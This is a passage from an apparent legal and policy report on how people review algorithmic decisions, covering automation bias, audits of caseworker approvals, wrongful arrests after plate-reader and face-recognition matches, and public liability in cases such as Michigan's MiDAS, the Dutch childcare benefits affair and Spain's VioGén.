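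More time helps only if the reviewer has evidence to examine. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, but they used them to discuss the evidence. A lone caseworker given only the number 87 could look at it for an hour and learn nothing. A reviewer with a thick file has evidence, but a daily quota can leave no time to read it.

Reviewers may also risk more blame when they disagree with a tool. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined a policy that Kentucky introduced in June 2011. Bail judges already received risk scores, and the policy added an explicit recommendation not to require money bail when the risk was low or moderate. In borderline cases, the recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, although it gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation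 can share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it.

Elections had a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the advice more often seems to have achieved little.

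In the invented case, the supervisor had told staff to treat any score above 80 as suspect, so a caseworker who wrongly clears the woman has ignored an instruction, while one who wrongly suspends her benefit has followed it.

There is less evidence on feedback, partly because reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. A judge who jails someone cannot learn what that person would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that researchers have the same problem because their data come from the decision system they are trying to improve. A benefits agency could learn more than a court because it can recheck whether someone was entitled to the money. But if someone loses a benefit and doesn't appeal, and nobody rechecks the file, the caseworker will count the suspension as a success.

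Explanations may help reviewers catch some errors. Walter (2023) describes an experiment in which more people recognised a biased algorithm after reading a simple explanation of how it worked.

### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 10,000 people, 500 of whom are ineligible. Its tool correctly flags 400 of those 500 (80%), but it also flags 950 of the 9,500 eligible people (10%). About 70% of its flags are therefore wrong.

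The agency penalises everyone the tool flags unless a reviewer dismisses the flag. The table compares four kinds of review. The second and third rows are based on the generous assumption that the reviewer never dismisses a correct flag.

| Review | Eligible people penalised | Ineligible people caught | Share of flags overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 400 | 0% |
| Catches 30% of wrong flags | 665 | 400 | 21% |
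| Catches 90% of wrong flags | 95 | 400 | 63% |
| Overrides 63% of flags at random | About 348 | About 147 | 63% |

The second and third rows differ by 570 people, who keep or lose their income depending on the quality of review. If caseworkers accepted wrong flags as often as the Indian health workers accepted wrong answers, the agency would penalise about 558 eligible people. The tasks are too different for this to be a forecast, but it suggests that the 30% reviewer is plausible.

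Good review also takes a lot of time. One person could spend ten seconds on each of the 1,350 flags in less than four hours, but spending an hour on each would take roughly eight months of full-time work.

Improving the tool could prevent as many wrongful penalties as improving the review. If the tool wrongly flagged 2% of eligible people instead of 10%, there would be 190 wrong flags, and even the reviewer who catches only 30% of them would leave 133 people wrongly penalised. Raising the score needed for a flag might achieve this, but the tool would then miss more ineligible people than the 100 it already misses, and a reviewer who sees only flagged files will never find them.

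### The moral crumple zone

If the agency wrongly penalises 665 people, each of their files carries a caseworker's name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in positions like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person closest to a complex system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

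Her argument fits a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not Uber, the company running the test. The operator's job was to watch the road throughout, so she was not blameless. But Uber had asked her to stay alert while a machine did nearly everything, which people do badly.

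A benefits agency can do the same by setting a quota that leaves ten seconds per file. When the errors are discovered, it can say its policy required a proper review and staff failed to do one. Vicarious liability limits how far this protects the agency, but the caseworker may still face discipline and public blame.

Elish's argument concerns who gets the blame and does not require agencies to remove human reviewers. An agency can keep its caseworkers while accepting responsibility for the conditions in which they work. Removing them could remove the only way to correct the tool's errors. Without any review, the agency in the example would penalise 950 eligible people instead of 665. In Allegheny County, staff who could see the real records protected some families from a faulty calculation that the software could not detect.

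Elish describes operators who take the blame for a machine's errors, whereas Albright describes judges who avoid some blame by agreeing with the machine. Both can happen, because a caseworker who approves a bad score can be blamed for it but has at least done what colleagues do, unlike one who overrides a good score. Caseworkers who want to protect themselves therefore have a reason to approve scores, even if doing so does not protect them completely.

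### Records that show a real review

A written policy or a signature gives a court little evidence of whether staff caught errors, and a public register may not add much. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a Dutch city's register entry for a tool that helps caseworkers assess welfare eligibility. The entry described the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure, but it took workshops and interviews with eight city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners to identify dangers such as wrongful denials that people could not contest.

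Override rates are more informative if the agency knows roughly how often its tool is wrong. In the example above, about 70% of flags are wrong, so a caseworker who overrides 1% of them is almost certainly rubber-stamping. A 21% override rate still leaves 665 people wrongly penalised, although it sounds like independent judgment. Even a 63% rate could come from an excellent reviewer or from one who decides at random. Separate figures for each caseworker would help, because an average can hide a few people who approve every flag.

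Time per case has a similar weakness, because it can reveal that no review took place but not whether a review was good. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without one, although the chatbot greatly changed their answers.

The best evidence comes from auditing flags that caseworkers upheld. The agency would draw a random sample of these flags and have another official decide each case again, without seeing the score or the first decision. In the example, about 62 of every 100 upheld flags would be wrong if caseworkers caught 30% of the errors, but only about 19 if they caught 90%. A modest sample is enough to distinguish these two catch rates. The agency should also sample overridden flags to see whether caseworkers dismiss correct ones.

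Benefits offices can measure how well staff work with a tool. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that state and federal teams in the United States already check a random sample of unemployment benefit decisions every quarter. It also describes a trial in Colorado of a tool that drafts questions for claimants and employers, which recorded how long staff took and how they edited the drafts. Staff rated the tool highly, and results with it were better than the office's historical records. But staff who used the tool did no better than staff in the same trial who worked without it. Agencies should therefore be wary of using staff surveys or before-and-after comparisons in court as proof that people and software work well together.

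An agency can also design the review process to produce evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the tool's, and give reasons when they agree with it as well as when they disagree. Comparing the first judgment with the final decision shows whether the tool changed the reviewer's mind. Requiring reasons only for disagreement makes agreement the easier choice. The written reasons are weaker evidence than the first judgment, since staff under pressure may paste in the same sentence each time.

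Proving automation bias in a particular case will remain difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes expert testimony as the only workable method for now, partly because people often disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. Benefit entitlement is easier to check than fairness in hiring, so an expert could draw firmer conclusions from an audit of suspended claims. For the woman with the score of 87, a finding that 62 of 100 upheld flags were wrong would be stronger evidence of failed oversight than the ten seconds logged on her own file. The agency would have such a figure only if it had audited its approvals.

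## What must police check before they act on a computer match?

Reviewers catch a tool's errors best when they have information from another source. Police instructions usually reflect this by telling officers to treat a match from a database, plate camera or face search as only a lead and to confirm it before they act. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment sets the legal minimum by banning unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer needs "reasonable suspicion", based on specific facts, to stop someone briefly, and the stronger "probable cause" to arrest them. Neither standard requires the officer to be right, so lawsuits over false matches tend to depend on how much the officer had to check.

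### Warrants that no longer existed

Two Supreme Court cases about out-of-date records provide background. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The patrol car's computer showed a warrant for him, so the officer arrested him and found marijuana. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but nobody had updated the record.

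In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an investigator in Alabama asked whether there were any warrants for Bennie Herring, and a neighbouring county's computer showed one. When a clerk there looked for the paper copy, she learned that a court had withdrawn the warrant five months before. She gave a warning within about 15 minutes, but the investigator had already arrested Herring and found drugs and a pistol.

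Evans and Herring both asked the courts to exclude the evidence, and both lost. The Supreme Court reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct, and that it would deter very little where a court clerk had made the mistake or where the police error was isolated carelessness. Neither ruling made the arrest lawful. In *Herring* the justices assumed that the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment and decided only whether prosecutors could use the evidence.

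In *Evans*, Justice O'Connor wrote separately that police could not reasonably rely on a records system that had no way of staying accurate and routinely led to false arrests. The *Herring* majority accepted that relying on a warrant system might be reckless if its errors were systemic. An officer can therefore trust a record that is normally right, but has a weaker excuse for trusting a tool the force knows is error-prone.

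### One wrong digit

San Francisco's police used cameras on patrol cars to read passing number plates and compare them with a list of wanted ones. The federal appeals court for the western states described the system in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014). Nobody disputed that the cameras sometimes misread a plate. The force trained officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was on the wanted list before stopping a car.

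Late on 30 March 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old woman with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a police car with a camera that read number plates. The camera read a 3 on her plate as a 7. It was dark, and the photograph was too blurred to read. Officer Esparza, one of the two officers in the car, could not see the plate itself. The officers already had a suspect in custody, so Esparza radioed the number for someone else to act on. The dispatcher confirmed that the number was wanted, but said it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

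Sergeant Kim heard this, saw the Lexus and noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched. He followed Green while he waited for backup and stopped behind her at a red light, but never read the whole plate. At least four officers then pointed guns at her while Kim ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. He checked the full number and discovered the mistake only after searching her and the car. He later admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the full plate earlier.

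Neither officer made the most important check, which was whether the wanted plate number was the one on Green's car. Esparza confirmed only that the number was wanted. Kim could easily have read the plate but assumed that Esparza had done so. No written policy assigned the check to either of them. A benefits agency can make the same mistake if caseworkers assume that a data team has confirmed each match, while the data team assumes that caseworkers will.

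American law lets officers rely on what colleagues tell them if that is reasonable. The appeals court said that if Esparza had looked at the plate, misread it and reported it as confirmed, Kim could have acted on his word. But Esparza had never claimed to have looked. The trial judge had treated his silence as a sign that he had checked, and dismissed the case. The appeals court called this reading plausible but sent the question to a jury, because a judge may decide a case without a jury only if no rational jury could find for the other side.

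A jury could also consider the grey truck. The city's lawyers argued that a plate from a different vehicle suggested further wrongdoing, since a thief might put stolen plates on another car. The judges thought the mismatch could equally have been a reason to look again, especially since the camera often made mistakes.

They also held that a jury could find the response excessive even if Kim had good reason to stop the car. Green had obeyed every order, the officers outnumbered her, and nothing suggested she was armed. Drawing guns and using handcuffs could turn a brief stop into an arrest, which requires probable cause. The court denied Kim qualified immunity at that stage but did not rule that Green had won. The city paid $500,000 to settle lawsuits over her detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019).

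### The Detroit settlement

An officer can check a plate match by comparing the characters, but can't check a face match as reliably by comparing two photographs. The officer will probably see a resemblance, because the software selected one photograph for its resemblance to the other, and people are poor at identifying strangers, as the judges in *Bridges* observed. Police therefore need other evidence to check a face match, such as proof of where the suspect was at the time.

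Detroit's police did not have that evidence when they arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 shoplifting. Their software had wrongly matched a blurred image from the shop's video to his driving licence photo. A security contractor then picked him out of a photo line-up, but the contractor had only watched the video and had not seen the thief in person. A detective obtained a warrant, and Williams, who is Black, spent 30 hours in custody. His lawsuit alleged that the detective left out important facts and so misled the magistrate who approved the warrant, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped to represent him.

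In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city did not admit liability, but it accepted new rules that a judge can enforce for four years. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), sets out what police must do at each stage:

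- **Search:** Officers may use the software only to investigate serious violent crimes and the gravest kind of home invasion. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree before anyone treats a result as a lead.
- **Line-up:** A supervisor must first make sure that other reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
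- **Warrant:** Police may not request one on the strength of a match and a line-up alone. Two commanding officers must approve the request in writing.
- **Disclosure:** The request must include a report on the search. The report shows the image that police used, lists any defects in it, and warns that every result is false if the culprit's photo is not in the database.

Under these rules, the police could not have run a face search in Williams's case, because shoplifting is not on the list of crimes. The city also had to review its earlier cases, back to February 2017, and notify prosecutors of any arrest or warrant that had no independent support.

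The policy is unclear about eyewitnesses. It lists "eyewitness testimony" among the ways to establish probable cause, but rules out relying on a match plus a line-up identification. The most likely explanation is that a witness can provide independent evidence other than a line-up identification, for example by recognising the suspect as a neighbour.

Another man, Michael Oliver, had sued Detroit over his arrest in July 2019, and the same detective was a defendant in both cases. Police had searched with a distorted still from a phone video and wrongly accused Oliver of snatching the phone. The city's lawyers argued that an eyewitness had identified him, that the warrant was valid and that the detective had not personally arrested him. They withdrew their request for judgment during settlement talks, and Oliver received $110,000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver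 v. City of Detroit*. Both cases settled, so no judge ruled on those defences.

### Why the line-up adds so little

A line-up is weak confirmation of a face recognition match, even though it relies on a witness's memory instead of software. The software has already searched a large collection of photos for someone who resembles the culprit, so if it finds an innocent lookalike, the witness is likely to be misled by the same resemblance. The ACLU (2024) argued in a later Detroit case that an identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive".

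A line-up is a much weaker check on a face-search lead if the innocent suspects look like the culprit, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose police have 200 leads from face searches, half of them right, and put each suspect in a line-up before a witness. Witnesses pick 80 of the 100 guilty suspects. If the innocent suspects did not particularly resemble the culprit, witnesses might pick only 10 of them, and 89% of the picks would be right. If the innocent suspects were lookalikes, witnesses might pick 60 of them, and only 57% of the picks would be right, little better than the 50% for the leads alone.

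Good line-up procedure does not remove this problem. An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect cannot hint at it to the witness, but the lookalike is still among the photos. Detroit's police chief acknowledged in August 2023 that including the person who looks most like the suspect can taint a line-up. The Detroit rule therefore requires other evidence before the line-up, in addition to a fairer line-up.

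### Woodruff's arrest

The chief was responding to the case of Porcha Woodruff. In January 2023 a Detroit man, Laurence Walker, reported being carjacked at gunpoint and told police about a woman he had spent time with beforehand, who seemed to be an accomplice. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. The investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, got images of her from the station's cameras. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what happened next.

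A face search produced 73 candidates. An analyst narrowed them down to Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager agreed. The image was not sharp, and the woman in it wore a hat that hid her forehead and eyebrows. The police could not show how the analyst had chosen Woodruff over the other 72.

Another detective then prepared a photo line-up with an eight-year-old police photo of Woodruff, not the one the software had found. Walker picked her and said he had spent hours with the woman. He had also told police that they had been drinking and that she might have drugged him.

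LaShauntia Oliver wrote the warrant request. A police captain approved it, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. By then, five people had reviewed or approved some part of the work, but none had noticed that police had identified the wrong woman.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. LaShauntia Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, because the woman in the video was plainly not pregnant. Oliver told her superior but believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. She also told the magistrate at that day's hearing, who said only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. Prosecutors did not drop the charges until 7 March. Meaningful human involvement requires, among other things, the power to reverse a decision, which Oliver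 lacked.

### Why Woodruff lost

Woodruff sued, and the two sides later agreed to drop the city from the case. Judge Levy ruled for the officer, LaShauntia Oliver, in August 2025. She first rejected the argument that Oliver was not responsible for the arrest because other officers had carried it out. Oliver had led the investigation and written the warrant request, and Levy found that this was enough to make her responsible.

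But probable cause requires only more than a "mere suspicion", so police can have it against an innocent person. A warrant that looks valid and was approved by a magistrate is normally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. Levy judged the warrant by the officer's written request, which described Walker's account and the petrol station video. She held that the officer had no duty to keep investigating, because the officer knew of nothing that pointed to Woodruff's innocence. Woodruff's lawyer argued unsuccessfully that a 15-minute drive to her house would have revealed her pregnancy.

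This rule exists because police can always make one more inquiry, and if every omitted step could lead to damages, officers might hesitate to arrest dangerous people. Its weakness is that an officer who investigates less may be less likely to be held liable. If LaShauntia Oliver had seen Woodruff before applying for the warrant and left the pregnancy out of the application, Woodruff would have had a much stronger case.

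Levy did not decide whether the face search had tainted the line-up. The ACLU had raised that argument in support of Woodruff, but Woodruff's lawyer told the court he was not adopting it. Levy clearly took the argument seriously and described the technology's flaws at length. She added that the officer would probably have qualified immunity anyway, because she had no warning from any earlier case against relying on a face search. The ruling is therefore weak authority for the view that a match plus a line-up amounts to probable cause.

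Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal (Insurance Journal, 2025), but there appears to be no appeal ruling as of early December 2026. The question could also come up in criminal cases. In April, NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, cited *Woodruff* and research on face recognition in a brief to an Ohio appeals court.

### What the magistrate was not told

A valid-looking warrant does not protect an officer who obtained it by misleading the magistrate. In Levy's court, a claimant must prove that the officer made a false statement or left out facts, and did so deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The false statement or omission must also have mattered, which the judge tests by removing the false statements from the request, adding the missing facts and asking whether the corrected version would still show probable cause.

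Woodruff pointed to three omissions from the request. It did not mention that her line-up photo was eight years old, but there was no sign that the officer knew this. It also left out her pregnancy, which the officer did not know about. Her best argument concerned a tattoo. The officer had read police records showing that Woodruff had one on her upper right arm, and had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Levy thought that leaving this out might have been negligent, but negligence was not enough. She also found that including it would have made no difference, because the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view.

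Robert Dillon's lawsuit, filed in Florida on 10 June 2026, has more facts to rely on here. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos through the software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked him out of a line-up, and the Jacksonville Beach police obtained a warrant for his arrest, although he lived more than 300 miles away.

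According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the warrant request did not mention that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant. It also left out Dillon's statement that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of plate-reader records that had not found his car near the restaurant.

If these allegations are true, the police knew facts that pointed away from Dillon and did not tell the magistrate. The strongest is that he lives five hours from the fast-food restaurant, so he is unlikely to be a regular there. A magistrate who knew this might well have refused the warrant. The plate search is weak evidence by itself, because cameras do not cover every road and he could have used another car. His denial is also weak, since guilty people deny things too. Dillon still has to prove that the police left out where he lives deliberately or recklessly.

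Detroit's policy expressly requires officers to disclose the search report, so an officer who leaves it out will find it hard to call the omission innocent. But if the officer attaches the report and the magistrate signs the warrant anyway, the officer has a stronger defence against these claims. A warning about blurred images protects the suspect only if the magistrate reads it and is willing to refuse the warrant.

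In Dillon's case, one agency ran the search and another sought the warrant, which can leave nobody fully responsible for checking the match. Something similar happened in Fargo, North Dakota, where police used a face match to link Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to a bank fraud. Officers arrested her in July 2025, and she spent months in jail before lawyers showed in December that she was not the suspect. Ballweber's *Attorney outlines potential lawsuit plans* reported that Lipps had hired lawyers but not yet sued.

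Police can hardly judge how far to trust a match if they do not know which system produced it. Fargo's police at first said that they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026 their chief apologised, having learned only the week before that the match came from a neighbouring department's software, not a state database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

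The ACLU has counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests after false face matches (ACLU of Georgia). Lawyers can use this list to argue that police can no longer excuse such errors as isolated, as they did in *Herring*. The list does not give an error rate because it omits searches that led to the right person and mistakes that nobody discovered.

### Arrests on the spot

An officer who arrests someone without a warrant cannot rely on a magistrate's approval. In September 2023, a face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there, and security staff called the police. Officer Richard Jager looked at Killinger's driving licence and arrested him, even though the name on it was different from the banned man's.

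In a recording quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Jager told Killinger that the software showed "a 100% match", and that a reasonable person would conclude that Killinger was one man with two IDs in different names. San Francisco's lawyers had explained away the grey truck in much the same way. Both treated evidence against the match as a sign of another offence, which makes it almost impossible for a suspect to disprove the match.

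Killinger sued Jager, and federal judge Miranda Du later allowed him to add the city as a defendant. The lawsuit also alleges that poor training led Reno's officers to make thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, as Biometric Update reports in *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Du's decision does not establish that the city broke the law.

US immigration officers can now run face searches in the street themselves. Froude describes agents photographing protesters and observers without permission, using an app that the Department of Homeland Security says can "determine or verify" who someone is. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a match from the app is enough to justify a stop or an arrest.

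Green's case would be a better precedent than Woodruff's for someone whom agents wrongly detained after such a match, because there would often be no line-up and no warrant. But *Green* is limited as a precedent because San Francisco did not dispute that an unconfirmed plate match was too little to justify a stop, and the department might well dispute this for face matches. Its lawyers could also argue that an agent checks the match by asking for identity documents. That would be a sensible check if agents were willing to believe the documents, but Jager believed the software rather than the licence Killinger showed.

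## When must the public body pay for the harm?

To win damages from a public body, a person needs a legal right to them, a loss that the law recognises, and proof that the body's wrong caused the loss. Even then, an immunity can defeat the claim. Police in San Francisco and Detroit each acted against the wrong woman, one because of a misread number plate and the other because of a false face match. San Francisco paid Denise Green $500,000 for the number plate error, and she had a claim that a jury could accept. Porcha Woodruff, who was arrested in Detroit on the face match, did not have such a claim and lost her case.

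A court may find a decision unlawful and still award almost no damages. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained a foreign prisoner awaiting deportation, because officials had followed a secret policy that contradicted the published one. He received £1 because officials would have detained him under the published policy too. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1978 about pupils whom Chicago schools had suspended without a hearing.

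If the state took money it had no right to, it generally has to return it, and nobody needs to prove carelessness. The House of Lords established this for unlawful tax demands in 1992. In the same way, the woman with the fraud score of 87 should receive her two months of benefit. Claims for harm that people suffered while the money was missing are harder.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $52 million system called MiDAS to look for fraud among benefit claimants. In many cases, the system itself determined that fraud had occurred. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024), the state later acknowledged that no human had checked its conclusions. Gilman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes penalties of 400% on top of the alleged overpayments,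 and more than a thousand bankruptcies.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also worked on. The 93% error rate that Gilman and many others give comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

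The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to cheat, so a reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The two rates also do not measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send them.

Most of the investigators' errors came from averaging wages over a quarter. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with staff involvement, and 72% of those reversals concerned averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for the whole quarter,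 so an investigator who relies on the average will wrongly conclude that the person worked while claiming.

Grant Bauserman had claimed benefits for about six months. In December 2014 the agency told him he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested online, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he no longer used. In both cases the agency eventually admitted it was wrong and returned the money, though Bauserman didn't get his back until three weeks after he sued.

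In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency argued that the lawsuit should be dismissed because claimants could already appeal. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices disagreed. They held that people can claim damages from the state for a violation of Michigan's constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The existing appeals dealt with who was entitled to benefits, but did not compensate anyone for losing property without proper notice or a hearing, which the constitution's due process clause forbids.

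The majority also held that the state is liable for its agents' actions whether or not they were following an official policy. Justice Viviano objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages, and that lawmakers could not know in advance which remedies the court would consider adequate. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the legislature had provided no compensation for these losses, and under Viviano's view the claimants would have had to wait until it did.

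This claim would have stood even if a human investigator had approved each accusation without contacting the person accused, because the complaint was that the agency took people's money before they could respond.

The justices had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, and the state settled for $20 million three months later, so no court established the facts. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. The agency had separately agreed to refund about $20.8 million after its review. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) explains that the settlement covered the later consequences of losing benefits and being accused of fraud, which the refunds did not.

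Most of the people accused got nothing from it. The agency's errors had affected about 40,000 people, but the settlement was only for those who had been made to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' law firm, puts their number at more than 3,000. That works out at less than $6,700 each on average, before legal fees. (A separate lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS*, targeted individual staff and contractors.)

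### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, compensation came mainly through political decisions rather than court rulings. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims afterwards. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why the model had scored an application as risky.

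The model selected people for checks, but officials stopped the payments and demanded the money back. They applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the childcare bill could force a family to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, not through the model, and the same rule ruined them too. Under that rule, a more careful official could have found that a family was honest and still demanded repayment.

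The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that held data on about 270,000 people. The parents received none of this money, because money from a fine on a ministry stays within the state.

The government compensated the parents through a scheme it announced in December 2020, shortly before it resigned over the affair. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, children receive up to €10,000, and parents with larger losses can claim more. Parents do not have to prove that the model selected them. By early 2025 about 69,000 had applied and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims, which implies at least €1.2 billion in basic payments. The scheme has been slow, especially for people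 with larger losses, because officials have to reconstruct what each family went through more than a decade ago.

Nobody could prosecute the Dutch tax authority itself, because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. In 2020 the finance ministry reported the authority to prosecutors, who considered whether it had discriminated or had knowingly demanded money that people did not owe. In January 2021 they declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because of this immunity. The Dutch Supreme Court had confirmed the immunity in 1994 in a case about a fuel leak at an air base, reasoning that the state acts in the public interest and that ministers answer to parliament for what it does. The immunity does not stop civil claims, so the state could still have to pay compensation.

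### A killing in Spain

Spanish law is unusually generous to people harmed by public services. Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, explains that the statute does not require fault, although courts sometimes introduce it indirectly. Claimants must show that the public body caused them harm that they had no legal duty to bear.

Since 2007 the Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level if they think she needs more. *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* (García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, 2023) reports that they usually leave it unchanged, and concludes that VioGén works much like a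 fully automated system.

In September 2016 a woman near Seville reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, a national police force, and asked for a protection order. Doctors had recorded marks on her neck and a bruise under her left eye. VioGén rated her risk at the lowest level, the officers did not raise it, and a judge refused the order. The next month her husband stabbed her to death in the street in front of their two children, Courthouse News reports.

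On 30 September 2020, Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay a woman's family €180,000. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, quotes the ruling at length. The officers had formally followed the protocol by completing the form and telling the woman about her rights, but the court did not think this settled whether the lowest risk level was right. It noted that officers could raise the score, and held that such cases need specialised officers who do more than collect data for an automated system.

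The judges relied on a dissenting opinion from the Council of State, which advises the government. According to the opinion, the officers could have looked for witnesses among the neighbours and investigated the woman's account that her husband had once tried to kill his first wife, but they did neither. On 22 September he walked into a municipal office while staff were interviewing her, and she was so afraid that she could barely speak. The office was in contact with the Guardia Civil six days before she died, but the officers still did not change the risk level.

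Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* describes the award as compensation for a calculation error. That could suggest that the software malfunctioned, but the court mostly criticized the officers for what they failed to investigate and for not correcting the result. Their power to raise the score made the ministry's position worse, because they could have protected the victim despite the software.

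The dissenting opinion is unconvincing where it treats the killing itself as proof that the assessment was wrong. If one in every thousand women at the lowest risk level later suffers a serious attack, an attack on one of them does not show that the police misjudged her risk. The injuries and the unasked questions are much better evidence of a mistake, because the officers could have known about them at the time.

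The ministry's best defence was that other people had caused the death, since the husband killed the victim and a judge had refused the protection order. The court replied that the police assessment, though not binding, gave the judge specialised information. A higher risk level would also have brought police protection, whatever the judge decided. The family had not claimed for judicial error, which has its own procedure in Spain.

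The other causes did reduce the award. The family had asked for about €376,000. The court gave each of her parents €20,000 and each child €70,000, partly because the police had caused the death only indirectly.

### A killing in New Jersey

June Rodgers sued after a similar sequence of events in the United States. In April 2017, a New Jersey court released Jules Black, whom police had arrested on a gun charge. Days later, Black allegedly shot and killed Rodgers's son, Christian. The state had recently replaced most cash bail with a system that relied on the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that judges in Dane County and Utah also used. Rodgers argued that the tool was defective and brought product liability claims against the foundation that developed it.

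In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Rodgers's claims because the risk assessment tool was not a "product" under New Jersey law. The foundation had not distributed it commercially, and it was not a physical object or anything similar. The judges treated it as information and recommendations, and thought that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free-speech problems. They stressed that they were not deciding whether risk assessment was a good idea. The ruling is non-precedential, so later courts do not have to follow it.

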